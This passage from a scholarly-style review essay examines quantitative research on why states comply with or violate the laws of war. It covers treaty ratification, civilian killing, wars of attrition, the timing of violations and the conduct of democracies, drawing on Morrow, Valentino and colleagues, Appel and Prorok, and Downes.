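Japan is a clear exception to the firewalls between issues, because it answered bombing by threatening prisoners. Its Enemy Airmen's Act of 1942 classed air raids on Japan as violations of international law and allowed courts to sentence captured airmen to death. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, convicted for his part in the Fukuoka beheadings, testified that the act was meant to prevent further raids. Only three of the positive correlations across issues are statistically significant, even at the 10 per cent level, and one of them (0.138) is between bombing and the treatment of prisoners.

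### Could military usefulness explain the ranking?

Perhaps armies comply with the laws of war when violations would gain them little, and compliance is best on chemical weapons because gas seldom wins battles. Morrow says that any battlefield advantage from chemical weapons may be fleeting. If this explanation is right, the scope for individual violations would have little to do with why compliance is better with some laws of war than with others.

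Military usefulness does not explain well which laws of war have the worst compliance. Killing prisoners or the wounded rarely wins a war, yet compliance with the rules protecting them is worse than with the rules on submarine warfare, even though submarine warfare could be enormously valuable. The American campaign against Japanese merchant shipping gave the United States what Morrow calls a huge strategic advantage. If usefulness alone determined compliance, compliance at sea should be among the worst.

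A more direct check uses 17 cases in which a side committed frequent major violations early in a war, although Morrow's model of timing predicted that it would not. For each, he judged whether breaking the rule favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated:

| Type of issue | Cases | Violator favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Little scope for individual acts | 11 | 9 |
| Wide scope for individual acts | 6 | 2 |

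The two favourable cases in the second row are France's restrictions on German and Austro-Hungarian civilians in 1914, both imposed by the government. None of the four cases involving prisoners or the wounded gave the violator a military advantage. Such advantage therefore seems to explain many sudden breaches of rules that governments control, but not the poor record on prisoners and the wounded.

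There are few cases, and Morrow made the judgments himself, after the event. The judgments also measure whether one side gained more than the other, which is not quite the same as how useful a violation was. A violation can be very useful to both sides, as the British and Germans may each have thought gas was on the Western Front, where their conduct was much worse than his model predicted. Soldiers' opportunities to commit violations on their own cannot explain the model's error, since private soldiers had no more access to gas in 1915 than in 1940.

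Central control, limited usefulness and fear of retaliation all predict restraint in the use of chemical weapons, and the data don't show how much each contributed. Some states credited with restraint had no gas to use. The argument that individual soldiers were responsible for violations is stronger for prisoners and the wounded, because soldiers often broke the rules protecting them and their governments usually had little to gain from it.

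## Treaty membership and the killing of civilians

The treatment of civilians has the worst compliance record of the eight issue areas in Morrow's data, so it is a hard test of the idea that treaties restrain states. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) tested the idea by estimating how many enemy civilians each side intentionally killed in the interstate wars of 1900 to 2003, rather than by rating conduct. They compared parties to the Hague or Geneva Conventions with other states and found no evidence that the parties killed fewer civilians, even when the parties were democracies or when both sides had joined.

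States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in wars against guerrillas, in long wars, and when they had expansive war aims. Valentino and colleagues argue that states kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or to damage the production that keeps the enemy fighting. On this view, a treaty would help only if the harm to a government from breaking it outweighed what it hoped to gain from the killing.

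### How the study worked

Valentino and colleagues drew on many sources, including reference works on war casualties, the *New York Times* and country studies from the Library of Congress. They split each World War into several battlefronts because different states did most of the fighting in different regions. This gave the World Wars extra weight in the analysis, so they repeated it without those wars and got consistent results.

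The study recorded each state separately in most coalitions. If one state commanded the coalition, as the United States did in the 1991 Gulf War, the study combined the coalition's troops and deaths but used only the lead state's treaty status. It refers to "signatories" but coded treaty status from lists of ratifications. Using one side's ratification alone did not change the findings.

They measured a strategy by the percentage of the war during which a side used it. The Boers, for example, fought the British with mobile conventional forces from October 1899, then used guerrilla warfare from July 1900 until May 1902. The Boers scored 70 because guerrilla fighting took up about 70 per cent of the war.

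The main model is an ordinary linear regression on the logarithm of civilian deaths. Taking the logarithm keeps a few wars with enormous death tolls from dominating the results. The findings held when Valentino and colleagues re-estimated the model on repeated random resamples of the data, and when they used a model designed for counts after removing several extreme cases.

### The size of the effects

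Appel and Prorok (2018), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, reused the same death estimates in a model with more controls, using 148 records from 79 conflicts. Their estimates indicate how precisely these data can measure anything. The ratios below come from a version of the model that also controls for whether the war came after 1945 and whether the belligerent was the United States.

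| Characteristic | Civilians killed, compared with a similar state without it | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Expansive war aims | 24 times as many | 5 to 120 times |
| Counterinsurgency | 19 times as many | 2 to 200 times |
| Attrition | 6 times as many | 1 to 32 times |
| Has ratified the relevant treaty | 2.4 times as many | 0.3 to 19 times |

In the same version, doubling the length of a war is associated with about 40 per cent more deaths, although that estimate is not significant at the 5 per cent level. All these ratios are approximate. Zero has no logarithm, so Appel and Prorok gave states that killed no civilians a logged value of zero. Each estimate therefore reflects both whether a state killed any civilians and how many it killed.

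It is also uncertain whether strategy and duration affect the killing of civilians or the killing affects them. Attacking civilians may harden the enemy's resistance and so turn a short war into a long war of attrition. Appel and Prorok could not test this because the data give one death toll for a whole war and do not show when the killing happened.

### What a null result can show

The range for ratification is wide enough to include both preventing about two thirds of intentional killing and ratifiers killing many times more civilians than other states. If ratifying a treaty really halved the number of civilians a state killed, a study with estimates this imprecise would detect the effect at the 5 per cent level only about one time in ten. For a four-in-five chance of detection, the treaty would have to prevent about 95 per cent of the deaths. The original model had fewer controls, which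 may have made its estimate somewhat more precise, but it relied on the same small set of wars.

The null result therefore rules out very little except a near-total effect. It would be wrong to cite it as proof that the treaties failed to protect anyone. Still, the data contain no hint of a benefit that a larger sample might have confirmed. Of all the versions of the model in Appel and Prorok's supplementary analysis, only two associate a state's own ratification with fewer deaths, and neither estimate is statistically significant. One of the two uses only 57 records from after 1945. The other leaves out strategy and duration. (The agreement among the remaining versions is less impressive than it sounds, since they mostly reuse the same wars.)

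Rough death counts add to the uncertainty. Random errors make the estimates less precise without biasing them, but errors may also depend on treaty status. If states that ratified treaties also tended to keep better archives and admit more journalists, historians would count a larger share of the civilians those states killed, which could hide a real benefit of ratification. Researchers can also misjudge intent when they decide which deaths in a bombed city the attacker meant to cause.

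Appel and Prorok reduced false precision by sorting the death tolls into four bands: none, up to 5,000, up to 50,000, and more than 50,000. A historian who cannot say whether an army killed 8,000 or 20,000 people can still put it in the right band. With the tolls sorted this way, ratifiers again did not kill significantly fewer civilians than non-ratifiers. Sorting does not correct for killings that left no record.

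A more basic difficulty is that the treaties gave civilians only limited protection from attack before 1977. The Hague rules prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns, but most large cities in a major war had some defences. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 deals with civilians at length, yet the ICRC notes that most of the law's protections for civilians apply to those in enemy hands, such as people under occupation. Additional Protocol I of 1977 made the rules on attacks much fuller. In the interview *How international humanitarian law develops*, the lawyer Theodor Meron credits the protocol with a major contribution to protecting civilians.

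Most of the contrast between parties and non-parties comes from wars before 1949, when the treaties covered civilians least. A state that had ratified the 1907 Hague convention and then bombed a defended city in 1943 counts as a party that killed civilians, but it is unclear how much the convention required of it. The study is therefore a reasonable test of whether joining these treaties was associated with less killing of civilians, but it offers little evidence on whether a clear ban on attacking them would work.

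### Why Morrow found an effect

Morrow studied roughly the same century and concluded that joint ratification improves compliance. The two results seem contradictory because they answer rather different questions.

Part of the difference comes from how the outcome is measured. Morrow's ratings include internment, deportation and other abuses that civilians survive, so a treaty could improve a state's rating without changing the number of dead. His scale also has a ceiling, so an army that massacred 50,000 people and one that massacred 500,000 could both receive the worst possible score, whereas a death count would distinguish them. Death counts respond most to the largest campaigns of killing, which governments usually order for strategic reasons. If treaties mainly help commanders prevent scattered violations by soldiers, the benefit would be easier to see in Morrow's data.

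The choice of outcome has affected other findings in this field too. Valentino and colleagues reach some different conclusions from the political scientist Alexander Downes, who recorded only whether a state victimized civilians. He also left out states he thought were unable to kill enemy civilians. Valentino and colleagues kept them and controlled for the balance of military power, because they considered that ability hard to judge objectively. But including these states makes an effect of ratification harder to find, because a state that could not reach any enemy civilians will have killed none whether or not it had ratified a treaty.

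Another possible explanation is that treaties work for some issues and not for others. Morrow's main estimate of the effect of joint ratification pools eight issue areas, so it could be positive even if the effect on civilians were zero. But this is only a partial explanation, because when bombing is excluded, his evidence for joint ratification comes mainly from the issues that soldiers control, and the treatment of civilians is one of them.

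Reciprocity may also work badly for protecting civilians. In most wars both armies capture some prisoners, so each can retaliate against the other's violations. But an army that fights entirely on enemy soil can harm enemy civilians while its own are safe at home. In Morrow's battle model, a pact cannot restrain a side that gains from violations if the other side cannot credibly retaliate. Joint ratification would then do little for civilians in an invaded country. It might do more where both sides could bomb or occupy each other's towns, although Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities in the World Wars even though each could retaliate.

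The units of analysis also differ. Morrow's overlapping pairs make his results look more certain than they are, and the death data have so few records that a moderate effect is easy to miss. Some of the disagreement could therefore be statistical.

The most convincing way to reconcile the two findings, however, is that the effect of joint ratification depends on the enemy's conduct. In Morrow's estimates, joint ratification ties each side's conduct more closely to the other's, for better or worse, so its effect can be lost in an average. Valentino and colleagues measured such an average. They controlled for strategy, war aims, power and several other factors, but not for how many civilians the enemy had killed, so their model could not have detected the pattern Morrow reports.

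A direct test would add the enemy's killing of civilians to the model and check whether the two sides' death tolls match more closely when both have ratified the treaty. This test would be weak because the data cover about 80 conflicts and have no dates to show who killed first. Even if Morrow is right, a treaty that strengthens retaliation as well as restraint gives civilians little guarantee of protection.

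### Allies and trading partners who have ratified

Treaties might also protect civilians through states that are not fighting. A government that depends on its allies for weapons or on its trading partners for income has reason to care what they think of its conduct. Appel and Prorok argue that a belligerent expects more punishment for killing civilians when the states it depends on have ratified treaties that prohibit such killing.

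To test this, they calculated the share of each belligerent's trade that was with ratifiers, and the share of its allies' combined military capabilities that belonged to allies who had ratified. These shares averaged 0.57 and 0.47, respectively. Belligerents with higher shares killed significantly fewer civilians.

The estimated effect is large. In the version of the model used for the table above, raising the ratifiers' share of allied power by 0.25 (say from 0.4 to 0.65) is associated with about a third fewer civilian deaths, and the same rise in their share of trade with about half as many. But the 95 per cent ranges extend from almost no reduction to a far larger one, so the evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

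Appel and Prorok tried to rule out other explanations. They controlled for whether a state shared its type of government, European identity or legal system with most of its partners, because belligerents that value civilian lives might choose like-minded partners. Powerful allies might also restrain a belligerent for fear of being drawn into the war, so Appel and Prorok re-ran the analysis on belligerents whose allies and trading partners included no major power that had ratified. They also dropped coalitions, dropped occupations, and kept one randomly chosen record per conflict. The coefficients on both shares stayed negative and statistically significant in every version, though in some only at the 10 per cent level.

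Another check is less persuasive. If relationships are what matter, ratifiers with no ties to the belligerent should have no influence, and Appel and Prorok report that the strength of such outsiders had no significant effect. However, the estimate for ratifiers outside the alliance network is −3.4, about twice the size of the estimate for allies. It is not significant only because it is so imprecise, so it does not show that outsiders have no influence.

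They also looked for signs of punishment after wars. A state's trade with ratifiers fell by about 5 per cent for each tenfold increase in the number of civilians it had killed, while its trade with non-ratifiers did not change. Only allies that had ratified were significantly more likely to end the alliance, but the estimates for the two groups of allies are almost identical (0.022 and 0.020). The estimate for non-ratifiers is less certain because there were far fewer records for them. The trade results therefore support the argument better than the alliance results.

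For each tenfold increase in the number of civilians a state killed, its trade with ratifiers fell by about 17 per cent if it had not ratified the treaty itself, but by only about 4 per cent if it had. This is puzzling, because one would expect a state that broke its promise to lose more trade. The partners may have cared about the killing rather than the breach, or perhaps the states outside the treaties were losing trade for other reasons. Appel and Prorok do not claim that this analysis is conclusive, since they could not observe how partners reacted during the war itself.

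Their main result nevertheless suggests that a treaty could reduce killing through pressure from a belligerent's allies and trading partners. They found no significant evidence that the influence of these partners depended on whether the belligerent had ratified. If it did not, a treaty could restrain parties and non-parties alike, and comparing the two groups would miss the effect. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions has a similar logic. Pressure from partners is not reciprocity between enemies, however, and it gives little protection from a belligerent that does not need its partners.

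### European states and everyone else

Valentino and colleagues also found no evidence that ethnic or religious differences between the two sides explained the killing of civilians. Fazal and Greene (2014), in *A Particular Difference*, thought researchers had been testing the wrong difference. Because the modern laws of war began in Europe, they asked whether European states behaved differently when they fought non-European ones. They added this distinction to the analyses by Downes, by Valentino and colleagues, and by Morrow. Civilian targeting and noncompliance with the laws of war in general were both significantly more likely in wars between a European and a non-European state.

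If two European enemies were more likely to have ratified the same treaties than a European and a non-European one, Morrow's measure of joint ratification may partly reflect whether each side regarded the other as entitled to the rules' protection. The treaty could still have contributed to compliance by defining who was entitled. But persuading an outsider to ratify would then do less good than his estimates imply, because its enemies might still treat it as an outsider. Power and war aims could also explain part of the pattern, since some of these wars were attempts to conquer much weaker opponents. Appel and Prorok control for European identity, and in most versions of their analysis the estimate is in the direction of more killing but is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

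All these datasets leave out most of the wars that European armies fought against people outside Europe. *Civilized Barbarism* points out that most research on civilian harm covers wars between or within states and ignores colonial wars. Few colonised peoples had a state that could have ratified the Hague conventions, so joint ratification was impossible in most of those wars.

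## Wars of attrition, desperation and the timing of violations

Since treaty membership is a poor guide to which states kill civilians, the explanation may lie in the war itself. Downes (2006) argues in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* that states target civilians either because they are desperate or because they want to annex territory.

As losses mount in a long, indecisive war of attrition, a government grows desperate to win and to save its own soldiers. Attacking civilians seems to offer a way to keep fighting with fewer losses while pressing the enemy to give up. In a war of annexation, the attacker has a motive to target civilians from the start. The people who live on the land can threaten the invading army now and rebel later, so the attacker kills them or drives them out.

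Downes uses the term civilian victimization for both direct attacks on civilians and strategies that fail to distinguish them from soldiers (Kinsella 2008, *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*). The term therefore covers a blockade that starves a whole country.

### The evidence for Downes's two causes

According to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), Downes's dataset covers 100 interstate wars. It gives low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths for each side and separately codes, as yes or no, whether a government targeted civilians. Downes's analysis of wars from 1816 to 2003 supports both causes. Valentino and colleagues also found more killing in wars of attrition. Appel and Prorok's estimates, though imprecise, suggest that attrition and expansive war aims both have large effects.

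Downes doubts that hatred of a foreign people is an independent cause of victimization. In Kinsella's summary, he finds no link between cultural or racial differences and victimization, and thinks that governments start calling the enemy barbarous once the fighting becomes severe. Fazal and Greene's result for wars between European and non-European states counts against this view, since it comes partly from a reanalysis of his work.

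His interstate data exclude most colonial wars, although many were wars of conquest. *Civilized Barbarism* examines 193 cases of colonial war over the same period and finds that three-quarters of the states involved targeted civilians. The annexation argument would predict roughly this result, but the article also attributes the violence to norms and institutions specific to colonial rule.

### The British blockade of Germany

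Downes's case study of desperation is the blockade of Germany in the First World War. Britain's first list of forbidden cargoes, in August 1914, banned arms and explosives outright but food and fuel only if they were going to the armed forces. That autumn the government expressly did not intend to starve German civilians, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade of Germany*. On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the seas around the British Isles a war zone, in which its submarines would sink Allied ships without warning. On 1 March Britain and France announced that they would stop food as well, according to Downes, as quoted by CounterPunch (2015). The Dublin Review of Books notes that estimates of civilian deaths from the blockade range from about 400,000 to more than 750,000.

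Britain tightened the blockade after seven months of war, once hopes of a quick victory had gone, which fits the desperation argument. But it announced the change 25 days after Germany announced its submarine campaign, which fits retaliation equally well. Germany was itself responding to British controls on trade through the North Sea. The dates alone cannot show whether Britain would have stopped food shipments without the submarine campaign.

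The historian Hew Strachan raises other objections in *Victims of War* (2008). He criticizes Downes for blaming the blockade alone for the fall in German food production, when Germany had also moved farm workers into the war effort and mismanaged food distribution. He also criticizes Downes for attributing all of Germany's excess civilian deaths, many of them from tuberculosis, to malnutrition. These criticisms bear more on how many deaths the blockade caused than on why Britain imposed it. Strachan thinks the British hoped hunger would turn the German people against the Kaiser, so the policy reflected a theory about the German regime as well as anxiety about losses.

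### Does it help to win?

Cochran and Downes (2010), in *It's a Crime, but Is It a Blunder?*, distinguish coercive victimization, which aims to make a government surrender, from eliminationist victimization, which aims to remove a group of people. Expelling a population achieves part of the eliminationist aim directly, but bombing a city to coerce a government gains nothing unless that government gives way.

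Counting who won would be misleading in both cases. A government that starves civilians because its offensives have failed was already doing badly in the war, so the strategy will look less effective than it was. A state that clears land it has seized from a much weaker neighbour would probably have won anyway, so counting its victory may overstate the strategy's effect.

The best-known coercive campaigns had doubtful results. Downes concludes that the blockade contributed to Germany's decision to seek an armistice in 1918, but Strachan replies that the German high command sought it because of the military situation. The Allies believed that hunger had caused a revolution in 1918 and hoped that bombing would cause another in 1944, but it did not. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, stresses how well modern economies withstood such attacks. He describes submarines and poison gas as attempts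 to escape attrition that instead raised the cost of the war.

Belanger (2014), in *Fear, Hope, and War*, tests the opposite idea, that a state does better in war by keeping the rules because this gives its enemy more to hope for from a settlement. He finds support for this in wars from 1899 to 1991, except that keeping armistices probably made outcomes worse. However, the direction of cause is uncertain, because Morrow finds that losers comply less, and a winning side can more easily feed its prisoners.

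### When first violations happen

If desperation drove most violations, they should become more likely as a war drags on. Morrow's data appear to show the reverse, and he also concludes in his 2014 book that violations occur early.

In the IILJ draft, he uses survival analysis, a method that medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live. He counts the days from the start of a war until a side first breaks the rules in an issue area. He treats a side that never breaks them as having complied until the war ended. The hazard rate is the chance that a side that has complied so far commits its first violation on a given day.

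Morrow (2016) starts with a flexible curve that allows the hazard rate to rise, fall or stay level. The data support a special case, the log-normal curve, on which the hazard rate peaks almost immediately and then declines. It falls by more than a third in ten days, by more than half within a month, and to about an eighth of its original level within a year.

Yet the chance that a side has committed at least one violation grows from about 15 per cent after a month to over 30 per cent after six months, over 40 per cent after a year and over half after two years. Rounding these figures down gives the approximate daily risks below.

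| Period | Chance of a violation by the end of the period | Average daily risk for a side that has complied so far |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 15% | 0.54% |
| Months 2 to 6 | 30% | 0.13% |
| Months 7 to 12 | 40% | 0.08% |
| Second year | 50% | 0.05% |

In a war that lasts two years, fewer than a third of the first violations come in the first month. The daily risk of a first violation is higher early in a war, but a long war has many more days after the first month. But the median war in the data lasts only 237 days, and only a third reach two years.

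Two issue areas don't follow the pattern. The risk of a first gas attack peaks about a year into a war, mainly because the belligerents of the First World War began using gas in 1915. The risk of breaking an armistice also peaks late, because the two sides must first agree on one. Morrow adjusts for both and finds that the overall decline remains.

The hazard rate can fall even if no government changes its mind. If some armies would break the rules in almost any war and others in almost none, the first group soon commits violations and drops out of the count, and the risk among those left is low. This pattern is consistent with Morrow's battle model, in which a government that would gain from violations orders them immediately. It would also occur if undisciplined troops looted the first village they reached, without any strategic decision.

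### A first breach and a policy of mass killing

Downes and Morrow mostly date different events. Downes asks whether a government adopted a strategy of attacking civilians, while Morrow records a side's first violation, which may be minor compared with later ones.

France's first recorded violations against Germany came months before its far deadlier food blockade. The IILJ draft dates France's first violation against German civilians to 3 August 1914, when it began interning them, and its first violation at sea to 15 August, when it was seizing German merchant ships. France joined Britain in stopping food shipments the following March. The survival analysis leaves out the blockade, whether it belongs under civilians or conduct at sea, because France was already recorded as a violator in both categories.

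Downes's case studies suggest that such escalation is common. Kinsella credits Downes with showing that violence against civilians tends to get worse, whereas the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas expected it to become more selective as armies learned whom to target. A state that wants to annex territory, however, has a reason to attack civilians from the first day, so this half of Downes's theory predicts early violations, as Morrow does.

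### First violations late in a war

Scholars still disagree about which side breaks a rule that both have kept for a long time. Morrow's model predicts that the winning side does. To check this, he lists nine cases in the IILJ draft in which a side became the first to violate the rules on an issue after at least a year of war and went on to commit more than isolated violations.

| Violator and victim | Issue area | Date | Violator's military position |
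|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, United Kingdom | Prisoners | 10 November 1915 | Favoured |
| Serbia, Austria-Hungary | Prisoners | 18 November 1915 | Clearly losing |
| Italy, Austria-Hungary | Prisoners | 29 June 1916 | Even |
| France, Turkey | Prisoners | 1 September 1916 | Even |
| Germany, Italy | Prisoners | 24 October 1917 | Favoured |
| North Vietnam, United States and allies | Civilians | 5 December 1967 | Even |
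| Cambodia, Vietnam | Civilians | 30 April 1977 | Even |
| Iran, Iraq | Prisoners | 15 March 1983 | Even |
| Iraq, Iran | Chemical weapons | 21 October 1983 | Unfavoured |

No violator was clearly winning, and Morrow accepts that the list supports neither his prediction nor the view that losers break the rules to avoid defeat. Iraq comes closest to being a desperate loser, but in 1983 the fighting was still near the border and Iraq was not about to collapse.

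The nine cases on the list are weaker evidence against Downes's argument than they first appear. In his account, desperation comes from a costly war that neither side can finish, and the fighting was even in five of the nine. However, six of the nine concern prisoners, and mistreating prisoners does little to shorten a war or save a government's own soldiers.

Some violations came late only because the opportunity for them arose late. Morrow notes that Turkey and Germany had not previously taken large numbers of prisoners from the enemies in question. The dates can also be doubtful. For example, he connects Turkey's violations with the surrender of the British garrison at Kut in April 1916, five months after the date he gives.

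### Early violations that favoured the violator

The early cases fit the battle model better. Of the 17 cases of unexpectedly early major violations, Morrow judged that 11 favoured the violator.

The victim often had little to retaliate with. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing in 1935, and China had no chemical weapons to match Japan's in 1937. Germany destroyed much of the Soviet air force in the first days of its invasion in 1941, then bombed Soviet cities with little risk to its own. In 1982 Israel shot down 29 Syrian aircraft without loss, and Syria then stopped flying over Lebanon.

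France's advantage in 1914 came from geography. It held many more German and Austro-Hungarian civilians than Germany and Austria-Hungary held French civilians. Its fleet could also move freely while the British kept the German fleet in harbour. Within a month, Germany had lost almost two-thirds of its merchant shipping to seizure or to internment in neutral ports.

In three more cases, Israel (twice, in 1967) and Turkey (in 1974) broke or failed to enforce armistices while they held a local advantage, and they gained territory each time. These cases may help explain why Belanger found that compliance had benefits except when it meant keeping an armistice.

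However, Morrow selected these cases because a violation had happened. They show that many early violators had something to gain, but to show that advantage causes early violations, he would also need the cases in which a side had a similar advantage and held back. Without those cases, the list can't establish how often states with such an advantage committed early violations.

### How quickly the other side follows

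Once one side has committed a violation, the other usually commits one too within days, according to the IILJ draft. The estimated chance of this happening is over 40 per cent on the next day, about five in six within five days and 95 per cent within a month. Morrow excludes cases in which both sides committed their first violations on the same day.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with Morrow's own totals. At least one side committed violations in 398 of the 533 pairs, and in 121 of those (30 per cent) the other side complied fully for the whole war. If 95 per cent of sides followed within a month, that number should be far lower. Some wars ended too soon for a response, and the survival analysis leaves out violations that Morrow could not date, but these factors probably do not explain so large a difference. The estimates come from a fitted curve for a side with average characteristics,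 so they are better evidence that responses tend to be quick than of how many sides respond.

Even when one side's first violation follows the other's very quickly, it may not be retaliation. Pure coincidence is unlikely, since at the average risk for the first month a side has only about a 3 per cent chance of committing its first violation in any given five days. But both sides fight in the same battles, and when an offensive brings both armies into populated areas, or gives both their first large groups of prisoners, each may start committing violations within days without knowing what the other has done. Soldiers may also kill captives because they expect the enemy to do the same.

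Deliberate retaliation by a government can be slower. Germany interned French civilians only after the German public had learned that France was interning Germans, and Britain and France took more than three weeks to answer the submarine declaration. Morrow warns that the dates do not show whether a side meant its violation as a response, or how severe the response was. To establish retaliation, a historian would need orders or cabinet papers that give the enemy's act as the reason.

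### The intensity of the war

Morrow measures a war's intensity by battle deaths per 1,000 people in the pre-war population. The average in his data is 10.6, with a standard deviation of 14.3, so a few wars were far bloodier than the rest. Raising intensity by one standard deviation worsens compliance about as much as losing the war does. This effect is noticeably smaller than that of the issue area, or of the enemy's conduct when both sides have ratified.

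The result is consistent with Downes's argument that heavy losses push governments toward brutality, as is the finding that weak losers commit more violations than strong ones. But both measures describe the whole war, so they do not show whether the losses came before the violations. The violations could have come first and raised the death toll, since soldiers who expect the enemy to kill prisoners have reason to fight on instead of surrendering.

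If bitterness alone explained why the two sides' records of compliance resemble each other, those records should be more alike in the bloodiest wars. Morrow finds that both sides together comply less in intense wars, but that the gap between them is no narrower than in other wars.

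## Democracies and autocracies

A long war strains every belligerent, but a democratic leader needs the support of roughly half the voters, whereas an autocrat can rule with a much smaller group of supporters. Political scientists have used this difference to predict both that democracies will keep the laws of war better than autocracies and that democracies will break them more readily when a war goes badly.

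### What accountability should do

One argument that democracies comply better with the laws of war concerns norms. Democratic politicians compete within limits at home and may carry that habit into war. Autocrats, who are more likely to massacre their own civilians, may also value enemy lives less. A second argument, based on legal institutions, is that democratic leaders are used to obeying laws that limit their power, while autocrats use law to keep power and ignore it when it constrains them. A third argument concerns audience costs, since voters can remove a leader who publicly accepts a treaty and then publicly breaks it.

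Morrow points out in the IILJ draft that these arguments differ on whether ratification matters. If norms restrain democracies, they should hold back even when they have not ratified the relevant treaty, but if legal institutions or audience costs restrain them, ratification should make a large difference.

Accountability could also make democracies more brutal. Voters dislike casualties and tend to punish leaders who lose wars, so a leader stuck in a costly stalemate may bomb or starve enemy civilians, hoping to win with fewer losses. In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes (2007) finds qualified support for this view. However, other leaders also have reason to fear defeat. Valentino and colleagues cite work by Hein Goemans, who found that democratic leaders are more likely to lose power after losing a major war, but that leaders of semi-repressive regimes are more likely to suffer exile or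 execution.

The same concern for a country's own soldiers can protect enemy prisoners. In an interview with Rutgers, Geoffrey Wallace argues that democratic leaders are more sensitive to the risk that the enemy will retaliate against their troops. Voters' sensitivity to losses could therefore lead a government both to treat prisoners well and to bomb cities in the same war.

### Four sets of results

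| Researcher | Conduct studied | What democracy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Morrow | Eight issue areas together | Better compliance if the democracy has ratified; the worst record if it has not |
| Valentino and colleagues | Intentional killing of civilians | No clear difference, even for democracies that joined the treaties |
| Downes | Killing of civilians | More killing in wars of attrition than in other wars, and about as much as by autocracies in such wars, or perhaps more |
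| Wallace | Abuse of prisoners | Less than half the chance of the worst level of abuse |

Downes's findings and those of Valentino and colleagues may both be right. A study that averages over all wars might find no overall effect of democracy even if democracies respond strongly to attrition. With so few wars to study, it could also miss a moderate effect in either direction.

Downes finds that democracies kill more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, but it is less certain that they kill more than autocracies do in wars of attrition. He also finds no evidence that democracies kill fewer civilians because they choose easy wars, or that they have killed fewer in more recent wars.

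### Democracies that have and have not ratified

In Morrow's main estimates, the restraint of democracies that have ratified the relevant treaty is the third-largest effect, after the issue area and the response to the enemy's conduct when both sides have ratified. It is larger than the effect of losing the war or of fighting a more intense one. Among states that have not ratified, however, democracies comply less than nondemocracies.

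This pattern counts against the argument from norms, since a general respect for enemy life should not depend on a treaty. It fits explanations based on either legal institutions or audience costs, and Morrow's data cannot distinguish between them. Both explanations also require the assumption that enemy violations release a democracy from its promise. Otherwise it is hard to explain why, when both sides have ratified, democracies respond to violations about as strongly as nondemocracies do.

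Unlike nondemocracies, democracies that attach reservations to treaties comply slightly better than those that do not, although the difference is not statistically significant. Morrow suggests that democracies use reservations to settle specific objections to treaties they otherwise take seriously.

The poor record of democracies that have not ratified does not appear in the draft's simple averages. Where neither side had ratified, pairs that included a democracy had an average combined score of 3.64, slightly better than the 3.85 for pairs without one. These averages mix the democracy's conduct with its enemy's and do not adjust for differences between issues. The finding therefore depends on how well Morrow's model separates the effect of democracy from the effect of the issue.

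### Aerial bombing

When Morrow excludes bombing from the analysis, the extra violations by democracies that have not ratified fall by about a third. No treaty on bombing was in force, so every democracy that bombed cities counts as a non-ratifier on that issue. Democracies carried out most of the major bombing campaigns of the twentieth century, and Morrow notes that the United States had bombed extensively in every war it fought from the Second World War onward.

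Large bomber fleets are expensive, and many of the states that could afford them were democracies. Some of the apparent effect of democracy may therefore be an effect of wealth. Morrow's model includes relative power, but this only roughly reflects a state's ability to bomb its opponent, since a state can have a large army and few bombers.

American-led forces in Korea and Vietnam complied fully in their treatment of enemy wounded, but their bombing in the same wars received one of Morrow's two lowest ratings. General respect for enemy life cannot explain both ratings. Democracies' respect for law could explain the difference, because treaties protected the wounded and no treaty covered bombing. Military advantage could also explain it, since killing wounded men gains an army little, while bombing strikes the enemy at less risk to ground troops.

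Democracies committed nine of the 17 major violations that Morrow lists as unexpectedly early, including Turkey's violation of an armistice in Cyprus in 1974. All nine involved bombing, war at sea, armistices or restrictions on enemy civilians. Autocracies (Bulgaria, Japan and Germany) committed all four that involved prisoners or the wounded. Because these cases are a selected group, they don't show how often democracies break rules first, but the difference between issues is consistent with Wallace's findings on prisoners.

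Democracies sometimes mistreat prisoners. The draft's list of nine late first violations includes France's mistreatment of Turkish captives from September 1916. France is the only clear democracy among the violators, so the list offers little support for the idea that democracies turn to new kinds of violation as a war drags on. However, the list leaves out later escalation, such as the food blockade of Germany that Downes studied.

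### A democracy that ratifies alone

If ratification restrains a democracy whatever its enemy does, an enemy that has not ratified could take advantage of that restraint. Morrow argues that one-sided ratification by a democracy should weaken reciprocity for this reason. These are the averages and the numbers of pairs that the IILJ draft prints for one-sided ratification:

| Pairs included | Side that ratified | Pairs, as printed | Average gap in compliance | Average combined score |
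|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Democracy | 92 | 0.79 | 4.64 |
| All | Nondemocracy | 14 | 0.64 | 4.16 |
| At least one side committed violations | Democracy | 69 | 1.00 | 5.36 |
| At least one side committed violations | Nondemocracy | 11 | 0.86 | 4.88 |
| Both sides committed violations | Democracy | 56 | 0.75 | 6.00 |
| Both sides committed violations | Nondemocracy | 8 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

The draft appears to have swapped the numbers of pairs for democracies and nondemocracies. Elsewhere it gives an average combined score of 4.23 for all 106 pairs with one-sided ratification, but the printed numbers give 4.58. If the only ratifier was a democracy in 14 pairs and a nondemocracy in 92, the average would be 4.22, which matches apart from rounding. The same correction works for the other two groups of pairs.

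The evidence about democracies that ratified alone probably comes from 14 pairs, and both sides committed violations in only eight of them. The difference in the average gap (0.79 against 0.64) would disappear if the two sides had been one compliance level closer in two of the 14 pairs.

When both sides committed violations, the average gap between their scores is 0.75 whether or not the ratifier was a democracy. The only statistically significant difference is in this group's combined score, which is 6.00 for democratic ratifiers and 5.25 for others. In the democracies' conflicts, even the better-behaved side averaged about 2.6, between high and low compliance, so the scores do not suggest that democracies held back while their enemies took advantage.

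The comparison also does not control for the enemy or the issue. Democracies that ratified alone were almost always fighting autocracies, while some nondemocracies that ratified alone were fighting democracies. For example, Germany had ratified alone on gas when it fought the United States in the Second World War, and neither used gas against the other in battle. Cases like this improve the record of nondemocracies that ratified alone, for reasons that may have nothing to do with how they are governed.

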